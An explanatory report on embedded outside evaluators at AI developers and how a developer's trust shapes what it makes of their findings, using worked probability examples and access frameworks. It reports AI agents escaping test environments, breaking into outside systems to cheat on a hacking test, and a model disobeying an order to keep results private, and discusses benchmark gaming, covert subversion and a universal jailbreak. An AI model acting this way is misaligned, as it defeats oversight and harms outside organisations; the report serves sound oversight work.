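# Embedded evaluators at AI developers: how a developer's trust affects what becomes of their findings

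## What is an embedded evaluator, and why have AI developers agreed to host them?

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works temporarily inside an AI developer, with access to its internal systems, records and staff. The evaluator investigates what the company's AI models can and might do, and whether the company handles them the way it claims to, then reports on both. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, agreed to host the first such teams in autumn 2026.

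Outsiders have examined organisations from within for much longer than that. Bank supervisors, financial auditors, factory inspectors and people appointed by courts to watch over a company all do similar work. A *monitor* is any outside party whose job is to examine an organisation and report on it, and an embedded evaluator is a monitor who works inside an AI developer.

Embedded evaluators vary widely in how much they can see. The usual standard is *employee-level access* (some developers write "employee-like"), meaning access comparable to that of the developer's own staff who study the same question. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, described this more concretely in October 2026. In a passage Mother Jones quoted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said that for experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have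 access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Employee-level access is not full access, because the company's own safety researchers don't see everything it holds either.

A developer saves copies of a model while training it, and each copy is called a *checkpoint*. The developer releases the final checkpoint. The earlier ones are a record of how the model came to behave as it does.

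### The older practice

Until 2026, outside scrutiny mostly consisted of briefly testing a nearly finished model before its release. METR developed alongside this practice. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Time for *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop the tests. By mid-2025, such testing was well established. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said that it reported on their findings, where relevant, in the "system card" it publishes with a model.

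OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such assessments "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations", meaning that outsiders check the developer's own claims. Mint noted in *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* at the end of 2024 that no American rule required such testing.

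Short tests can find flaws in a model's safeguards. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the institute couldn't properly check the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe.

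The old and new arrangements overlap somewhat. Anthropic had already given the two government institutes access that allowed "ongoing testing", according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. That work concentrated on misuse, such as ways for outsiders to defeat the safeguards, rather than on how Anthropic trains its models or whether it follows its own rules during training.

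### What a test of the final checkpoint misses

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a test of hacking ability. The same summer, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be offline, then got into the real systems of outside organisations.

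The public had no access to the versions that attacked Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes another case from the same weeks, in which an unreleased OpenAI model was told to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face breach to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. A check just before release comes too late for such cases, because the danger starts when the developer's own staff begin to use the model.

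Internal use is also growing. Anthropic said in June that Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. A model used this way could in principle falsify experiments or make its successor less safe, though the July incidents are not evidence of this.

Training can also teach a model to pass tests. Suppose a developer notices that a model deceives users in certain scenarios and rewards it in training for honesty in similar ones. If the finished model does well on a deception test, it may have become more honest or it may have learned what such tests look like, and the score is the same either way. An evaluator who has the training data and earlier checkpoints can investigate which happened, for instance by testing each checkpoint on scenarios unlike any in the data. Someone who has only the final checkpoint doesn't know which scenarios those would be. In *Evidence about risk should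 be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks this uncertainty affects the alignment scores that companies now publish (alignment is, roughly, whether a model pursues what its developers intend), because it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI gives a fair idea of how much lies outside a test of the finished model. Apollo is to assess four claims about "subversion", meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's announcement, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives them as follows:

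- training did not give models an incentive for subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

An outsider who has a few weeks with a finished model can work on the tests, and perhaps the reasoning. But checking the claim about incentives requires training data and records of how staff intervened in training, and checking the claim about internal use requires logs that only OpenAI has.

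Other risks lie in the company's procedures. An evaluator can't learn by questioning a model whether its test environment is properly sealed, whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system, or whether managers hold a model back when staff raise concerns, because these depend on the people involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Mint in 2024 that a company in a race easily talks itself into cutting corners if it has no hard constraints. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents therefore includes interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

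Embedding is not sufficient by itself. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not usually state their safety claims in a form that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Access removes one obstacle, but an evaluator with all of a developer's logs would still have to know what to look for.

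### The pledges, the accord and the first teams

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). As the first of three steps, he proposes that each leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators embedded within it, such as one from METR. The team would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, "report incidents", and help judge the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as of finished models. Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now."

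The wording is fairly demanding. "Ongoing" rules out a visit of a few days, "employee-like" sets the standard of access, and the list of duties covers the company's conduct as well as its models. The sentence does not specify who the team would report incidents to.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He called Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

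The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave
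- an internal team that checks those controls
- assessments by "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that test whether the controls function
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The Western Journal reproduced the wording in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories named no common auditor and no single method of testing. The external layer is also much weaker than the pledge Amodei and Altman had made two weeks earlier, in September. It includes no commitment to employee-level access or a continuing presence inside the company, and the only reader it provides for is a board committee, so a company could comply with the accord and still break the September pledge.

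Anthropic acted first. It named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, then announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had "started to give employee-like access to a team from METR". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic could require some redactions but not veto findings.

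On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics immediately objected that the access fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The company presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible, but he reads OpenAI's omission of the 12 September pledge as a sign of retreat from it. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so these assessments could still change.

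### The main evaluators

The organisations involved differ in size, method and closeness to the developers.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit that Barnes founded. It has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Apollo Research, based in Britain, studies whether models might covertly work against their developers. It is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months.
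- Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face breach together with METR.
- Transluce is a research lab that will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will analyse OpenAI's models while they are in training.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
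- Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to carry out model evaluations and adversarial testing for Anthropic.

These evaluators do different jobs. SecureBio is reviewing part of a document. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire is therefore partly supplying OpenAI with debugging help. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei described.

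### Why the developers agreed

Anthropic says it hosts embedded evaluators because it wants to be accountable to the public for its decisions, but publishing some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who pass on their evidence and conclusions. Amodei adds that, among rival developers, a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, and he calls embedded evaluators the key step for making such promises verifiable. He cites the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei seems to recognize this gap, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

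Outside pressure surely played a part as well. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the days around its November announcement, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that opinions on Amodei's essay go as far as "this is a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value.

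The terms of an agreement are better evidence of a developer's motives than the decision to sign, because each of these motives is a reason to sign. A developer that wants to be believed by the public or its rivals needs an evaluator who is free to report bad news. One that mainly wants to look responsible can allow the evaluator less freedom, and one that fears leaks will restrict access however sincere it is. Days before METR's entry at Anthropic became public, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them cited in the account that CNA carried.

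Two questions remain about embedded evaluators. The first is whether they can supply reliable information about a developer's systems, given the state of the science and how much they get to see. The second is how much the developer's trust in them determines what it shows them, what it lets them publish, and whether it believes an unwelcome finding and acts on it.

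## How does a developer's trust in an evaluator change what it concludes from a report?

An *adverse report* says that a serious problem exists. The problem may be real, but the evaluator may also have made a mistake, or may have been going to report a serious problem whatever the system was like. The developer often can't tell which from the report alone, so it relies on what it already thought of the evaluator. People outside the company have the same difficulty with a *clean report*, which says that the evaluator found no serious problem.

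### Competence, discretion and fairness

A developer's trust in an evaluator consists of at least three beliefs: that the evaluator gets things right (*trust in competence*), that it keeps secrets (*trust in discretion*), and that it is not trying to harm or flatter the developer (*trust in fairness*).

A developer can have one of these kinds of trust in an evaluator without another. It might consider an academic critic brilliant but determined to find fault, or a consultancy friendly but lacking expertise in training runs. It could also readily believe an evaluator's findings and still worry about leaks. AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

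OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. The dispute is about secrecy, and an evaluator could be drawn into a similar one even if nobody doubted its results.

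A developer that doubts an evaluator's discretion mostly responds by showing it less, which makes the evaluator right less often. Doubts about the evaluator's competence and fairness directly change how the developer reads a finished report.

### Believing, acting and allowing publication

A developer can accept a finding by believing it, acting on it, or tolerating its publication, and it may do any of these without the others.

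Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring system misses a tenth of what the developer's AI agents do. The developer's engineers reproduce the result the same afternoon, so everyone believes it. But a fix would take two months, the launch is three weeks away, and the managers decide that the other safeguards are good enough. Whether that decision is reasonable or reckless, more trust in the evaluator would not have changed it.

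A 2025 review partly illustrates this. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious person could retrain it to be dangerous, and asked outside experts to review its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine and explained why it had declined the rest. Across all reviewers, OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

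These figures measure only whether OpenAI acted on the advice. OpenAI may have agreed with some of the advice it declined. Its rules for the review excluded any recommendation it could not implement within 14 business days, even one it agreed with.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as highly dangerous. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, and it let METR publish this complaint. It asked METR to remove only a reference to an unpublished draft, and METR says this did not change its conclusions.

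### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to start using a new model internally and thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a particular dangerous flaw. A fair evaluator reports the flaw 80% of the time when it exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A hostile evaluator always reports the flaw, whether or not it exists. The developer is 90% sure that its evaluator is fair.

Suppose that in 1,000 such situations, the evaluator is fair in 900 and hostile in 100, and the flaw exists in a tenth of each group.

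| Evaluator | Flaw | Situations | Adverse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | exists | 90 | 72 |
| Fair | does not exist | 810 | 81 |
| Hostile | exists | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile | does not exist | 90 | 90 |

That makes 253 adverse reports, and the flaw exists in 82 of them. After reading one, the developer should put the chance of the flaw at 82/253, or about 32%.

If *p* is the developer's initial belief in the flaw and *t* its trust that the evaluator is fair, the general formula is

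P(flaw | adverse report) = *p*(1 − 0.2*t*) / [*p*(1 − 0.2*t*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.9*t*)].

A second developer also starts with a 10% belief that the flaw exists, but is only 30% sure that the evaluator is fair. By the same count, it would expect 751 adverse reports in 1,000 situations, 700 of them from hostile evaluators. The flaw would exist in 94 of those 751 cases, so an adverse report raises the developer's belief from 10% to about 13%.

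Suppose both developers delay using the model if the chance of the flaw is above 25%. This is a sensible threshold if a delay is a quarter as bad as the harm it would prevent. The trusting developer then delays and the wary one goes ahead, although they have read the same report and reasoned equally well. With these numbers, an adverse report changes the decision only if trust is above 80%.

A developer that initially gives the flaw a 1% chance would raise its estimate to about 7% after an adverse report from an evaluator it trusts completely, and would still go ahead. If its initial estimate is below 4%, the evaluator's reputation makes no difference to the decision.

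A developer that doubts an evaluator's competence discounts both its adverse and its clean reports. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluator is fair but careless, detecting a flaw 60% of the time when there is one and reporting one 30% of the time when there is none. An adverse report then raises the developer's belief that there is a flaw from 10% to 18%, and a clean one lowers it to 6%. An accurate evaluator's reports would have moved that belief to 47% and 2%. A developer that instead fears the evaluator is hostile discounts only adverse reports. It should give a clean report full weight, because a hostile evaluator would not have written one.

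### How a report changes trust

An adverse report also lowers the developer's trust in the evaluator. In the table, 153 of the 253 adverse reports come from fair evaluators, so trust falls from 90% to about 60%. The developer now correctly thinks that the flaw is more likely and that the evaluator is less likely to be fair.

Trust falls further when the report is more surprising. A developer that had given the flaw an even chance would still be 80% sure of the evaluator's fairness after an adverse report. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, build a theory of news on this effect. Readers who aren't sure how good a newspaper is will rationally judge it better when its stories fit what they already believed, so newspapers that want a good reputation have a reason to slant their stories towards those beliefs. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to be invited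 back has a reason to soften surprising news, though only evidence could show whether evaluators do so.

The loss of trust carries over to the next report. Suppose that, before anyone has checked the first flaw, the evaluator reports a second, unrelated one that the developer had also given a 10% chance. The developer's belief in the new flaw rises only to about 18%, and its belief in the first falls from 32% to 18%, because a second alarm is further evidence that this evaluator always raises alarms. A conscientious evaluator who reports several real problems may therefore find that the developer acts on none of them, even if it would have acted on any one reported alone.

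Checking the evaluator's reports helps a good deal. If the developer investigates the first report and confirms the flaw, its trust in the evaluator recovers to about 88%, while a false alarm would lower it to 47%. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly find that media slant should be weaker when readers can later learn what happened.

### What the public fears

People outside the company tend to have the opposite worry, that the evaluator is too close to the developer. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership from December 2025. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A reader who knows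 about these dealings may reasonably suspect *capture*, a monitor's drift towards serving the interests of the organisation it examines, though neither example shows that anyone would hide bad news.

Suppose the public initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the flaw is present. A fair evaluator is as accurate as before, and a captured one always gives a clean report. If the public is 90% sure that the evaluator is fair, it would expect 721 clean reports in 1,000 situations, with the flaw present in 84 of them, so a clean report lowers its estimate to about 12%. If it is only 30% sure that the evaluator is fair, it would expect 907 clean reports, with the flaw present in 228 of them, so a clean report lowers its estimate only to 25%.

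A captured evaluator never writes an adverse report, so the public knows that any adverse report came from a fair evaluator. In 1,000 situations, a fair evaluator would raise 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so the chance of the flaw given an adverse report is 240/310, or about 77%. This chance is the same at any level of trust above zero.

| Reader and fear | Report | Belief before | After, at 90% trust | After, at 30% trust |
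|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, fears hostility | adverse | 10% | 32% | 13% |
| Developer, fears hostility | clean | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Public, fears capture | clean | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Public, fears capture | adverse | 30% | 77% | 77% |

Some members of the public may think evaluators are alarmists, and they would discount an adverse report much as the wary developer does.

### Why bad news is most convincing from a friend

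Like the public, a developer is persuaded more by an adverse report from an evaluator it thinks may be too friendly than by one from an evaluator it thinks may be hostile. If the developer doubted an evaluator only because it might be too friendly, an adverse report would raise the developer's belief in the flaw from 10% to 47%, however strong the doubt. The same report from a possibly hostile evaluator raised it to 32% or 13%.

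Political scientists have studied this question for decades. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argues that a rational decision maker may do best to take advice from people who share her leanings, even when such advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this to foreign policy, arguing that when an adviser who usually favours a course of action recommends against it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

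In a variant of the example, delay is so expensive that the developer will accept it only if it believes the flaw is at least 60% likely. A fair evaluator's adverse report raises the developer's belief to 47% at most, so the developer proceeds whatever the evaluator reports. Suppose instead that the evaluator likes the company and raises an alarm only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens in 50% of cases where the flaw exists and 1% where it doesn't. An adverse report from this evaluator raises the developer's belief to 85%, and the developer stops. However, this evaluator misses half of the flaws, compared with a fifth for the fair one.

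In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) reaches a similar conclusion about mediators in international conflicts. The 2002 working paper of the same title compares two attempts to persuade a government to back down. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's ruling generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but they didn't believe him, and he later admitted that his sympathies were with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milošević that NATO was preparing to invade, and persuaded him to accept a deal over Kosovo. Kydd thinks this warning worked because Russia was Serbia's friend.

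His model also implies, less obviously, that a neutral mediator isn't believed either. A mediator who only wants to avoid war will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not it's true, because this makes both sides more moderate. The listener knows this and ignores the warning. To be credible, the mediator must care enough about the listener's goals that she would also report that the opponent was weak if that were true. But she also loses credibility if she is too loyal, because a mediator who favors a tough stance more than the listener does would encourage one even when it was dangerous.

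Applied to AI, this suggests that a developer can discount an evaluator's warnings without suspecting any malice. Evaluators who care only about preventing disasters lose nothing when a launch slips by two months, so the developer may expect them to warn on thin evidence. The developer would take the same warning more seriously from an evaluator who also wanted the product to succeed. The comparison is limited because Kydd's mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty and no evidence to show, while professional evaluators usually have some of both. Evaluators' reputations matter too. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, arguing that mediators from democracies are more credible because the press there is more likely to expose a deception, and they would then lose support at home.

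### How differing aims blur a message

So far the evaluator has had only two possible reports, but real findings come in degrees. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much detail an informed party can convey to a decision maker when the two want somewhat different things and the informed party can't prove its claims.

Suppose a flaw's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The developer wants the strength of its response to match the severity, while the evaluator wants a response 0.1 stronger. Each dislikes a response in proportion to the square of its distance from the one they want. If the developer believed the evaluator's numbers, the evaluator would report 0.6 for a flaw of 0.5. The developer would learn to subtract, the evaluator would add more, and the developer could no longer infer a flaw's severity from an exact number.

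In this case, the evaluator can still credibly report whether the severity is below or above 0.3, but nothing more precise. The developer responds with the average for the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An evaluator who sees a flaw of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between these, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the evaluator's and developer's aims were closer, the evaluator could credibly distinguish more grades of severity. Once the gap between their aims reaches 0.25, the evaluator's reports carry no information.

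This loss is easy to overlook because nobody in the example lies. If the developer suspects an evaluator of wanting a somewhat stronger response, the evaluator can still convey that a problem is serious, but may not be able to convey that it is less serious than last month's.

### Being trusted by both the developer and the public

The two halves of the worked example conflict when a company has to choose a single evaluator. An evaluator that has worked with the developer for years might be trusted at 90% by the developer and 30% by the public. Its adverse reports would get the developer to act, but its clean reports would hardly reassure anyone outside. An independent critic might be trusted at 30% inside the company and 90% outside, so its clean reports would reassure the public, but the developer would ignore its adverse ones.

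Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, analyse this choice for a politician who needs parliament's consent to a project. She should consult an adviser who shares her leanings to learn whether the project is any good, but one whose leanings are closer to parliament's to convince a sceptical parliament. A like-minded adviser can do both if parliament is only mildly sceptical, so the two aims conflict only when the scepticism is strong. An AI developer is in much the same position, and after the incidents of summer 2026 it probably can't count on the public being only mildly sceptical.

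*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult a well-aligned adviser, a better informed but more biased expert, or both. The leader may sometimes do best to leave out the well-aligned adviser, because this keeps the expert truthful. The leader drops the expert instead only if the expert's bias is large enough.

Whether a second evaluator helps a developer depends on which way each one leans. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) finds that consulting two experts always helps if they lean in opposite directions and never does if they lean the same way, and that a panel of extremists is worthless. A developer that hires two friendly firms may therefore learn no more than it would from one.

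A single evaluator might still gain the trust of both sides through a record of honesty. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd concludes that a mediator who sides with one party, or who cares only about cooperation, is ineffective at getting two parties to trust each other. But a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can overcome a limited amount of either problem. METR publishes under its own name, so it has such a reputation to protect, but evaluators only weeks into their first embedded assignment have little record for either side to judge.

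The developer's interest in publication also conflicts with the public's. An adverse report from an evaluator people think is friendly takes the public's belief to 77%, so a worried developer has the most reason to keep that kind of report private.

### When the evidence speaks for itself

A developer often has more to go on than the evaluator's word, which is all it has in the worked example. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the tradition of Crawford and Sobel from an older one, going back to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Much technical evidence fits the older tradition. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, found security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, it built an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).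 A developer can run such an attack to see whether it works, so it doesn't need to trust the evaluator on that point.

If a hostile evaluator in the example can produce the required evidence no more often than a fair one, the evaluator's type no longer affects the calculation, and the trusting and the wary developer both arrive at 47%.

Trust still matters for whatever a demonstration leaves open. A hostile evaluator can present a genuine transcript and leave out 500 harmless ones. Some findings, such as that training rewarded a model for concealment or that managers tend to ignore warnings, can't be demonstrated this way because they rest on judgment about scattered evidence.

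### Disbelief from interest

The example also assumes that the developer wants to know the truth. It may not, because a delay could cost it a lot of money and the people who assess the report may have built the system. Small changes to its numbers are enough to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and no outsider could show that any of the new numbers was wrong. The trusting developer, which put the chance of a flaw at 32% after the report, would go ahead if it lowered its trust from 90% to just under 80%, lowered its initial belief in the flaw from 10% to 7%, or raised its threshold from 25% to 33%.

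A developer that reacts strangely to a report may still be acting in good faith. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) discusses voters who come to like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. Psychologists often call this motivated reasoning, but the paper describes conditions under which a fully rational voter would do the same. A developer can also, without bad faith, give an outsider's warning less weight because it trusts its own staff. In experiments on judgment reviewed by Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), one source's information counted for less when the other sources were more credible.

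If a developer rejects an adverse report because the evaluator's methods are poor, it should also put little weight on the same evaluator's clean reports. A developer that publicises the clean reports and calls the adverse ones sloppy can't be acting on doubts about competence alone. It could still claim to fear that the evaluator is hostile, which does justify treating the two differently, so it matters whether the developer raised that fear before it saw the result.

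The developer's next step is more revealing. The wary developer puts the chance that the flaw is real at about 13%. If the flaw would cause a loss of 100 and a delay a loss of 25, going ahead means an average loss of 12.5. Running a conclusive check first, and delaying only if the flaw is real, would reduce that to about 3 plus the cost of the check. The check is therefore worth running if it costs less than about 9, which is more than a third of the loss from a delay. A developer that sincerely distrusts the evaluator has good reason to check for itself. If it cites distrust as its reason for refusing an inexpensive check, it is probably protecting its schedule.

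## What can embedded evaluators find out, and how reliable is it?

The records a developer shares with an evaluator determine which safety claims the evaluator can check, because different kinds of records bear on different claims. Many of these claims have the form "our models don't do this". A single counterexample refutes such a claim, but if the evaluator finds none, the strength of the evidence for the claim depends on how well the evaluator searched.

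### What each kind of evidence can show

Training records, which include the data, the rules for rewarding a model and the notes staff kept when they intervened, can help check claims about what training encouraged. If a developer claims that training never rewarded deception, an evaluator could refute it by finding a batch of tasks in which deceptive answers scored well. METR's July proposal for investigating incidents includes tracing misbehaviour to specific training runs, though METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

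Knowing how much hazardous material was in a model's training data also helps evaluators anticipate what the model can do, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appeared, which narrows down the stage of training that might have caused it. They can also expose an ability that later training has hidden. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they haven't trained to refuse harmful requests. If that version can help design a weapon, the developer can claim only that the released model usually refuses to help, not that it lacks the ability.

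Internal transcripts record what a model did at each step, often with its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Evaluators can use them to check the claim that models have not worked against the developer during internal use. A single transcript of a model trying to do so refutes the claim, but even a thousand harmless transcripts support it only if they are a fair sample of everything the models did.

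Monitoring logs show which alerts went off and how staff responded. An evaluator can use them to test the claim that the developer would catch a misbehaving model, for example by finding an episode of misbehavior in the transcripts and checking whether it set off an alert. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes also using records of how a company allocates its computing power. If these show a large training run that nobody has mentioned, the company may have lost track of its own activities or be hiding something.

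Interviewing staff helps evaluators check a company's claims about its procedures. For example, a company may have a written rule that any engineer can halt a launch, and an evaluator can ask engineers whether anyone has ever done so. Interviews are weaker evidence than records because people forget things and protect their colleagues, but evaluators often learn from interviews which records to ask for.

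### Levels of access and levels of confidence

Two frameworks from January 2026 are meant to standardise how people describe such arrangements. Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator gets to see when testing a model for dangerous abilities. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time, and combine the first two into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how confident an auditor can be about a whole company. The table gives an example of what an evaluator could and couldn't establish at each level.

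| Level | What the evaluator gets | Could establish | Could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, minimal information | A particular jailbreak works | The model has no hidden trigger for bad behaviour |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internals, substantial information | Retraining brings out an ability that prompts did not | How well the safety filters work when tested apart from the model |
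| AL3 | Full internals, comprehensive information | Internal signals linked to lying accompany a certain answer | Managers listen to staff who raise concerns |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months with one system | That system resists a set of attacks | The company has no riskier model elsewhere |
| AAL-2 | Months, with logs, computing records and interviews | A sample of the company's own tests took place as described | The company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor |
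| AAL-3 | Years, with authority to examine anything | Safety rules hold in practice across the company | No well-hidden deception remains |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification of the whole company | The company is not hiding anything important | The models have no flaw that is still unknown to everyone |

AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and considered the top two levels not yet feasible. An embedded team with employee-level access for several months would probably come closest to AAL-2. Audits at that level are much better at catching a company's honest mistakes than at catching fraud.

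An evaluator with deep access to a model can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from accurate findings about one part. For example, a company might guard its public product well but its research model much less, or change a safety filter the week after the audit. The Hugging Face attack fits the first example, since most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

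Access is also of little use without enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### The Hugging Face investigation

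In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises to investigate the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, worked under a contract with METR. They published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

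OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, covering 26 June to 13 July. The questions excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and the origins of the behaviour in training. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* pointed out that the incident lasted about two months, while METR's work concentrated on the week of the attack. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that week, so the investigators did not examine it fully.

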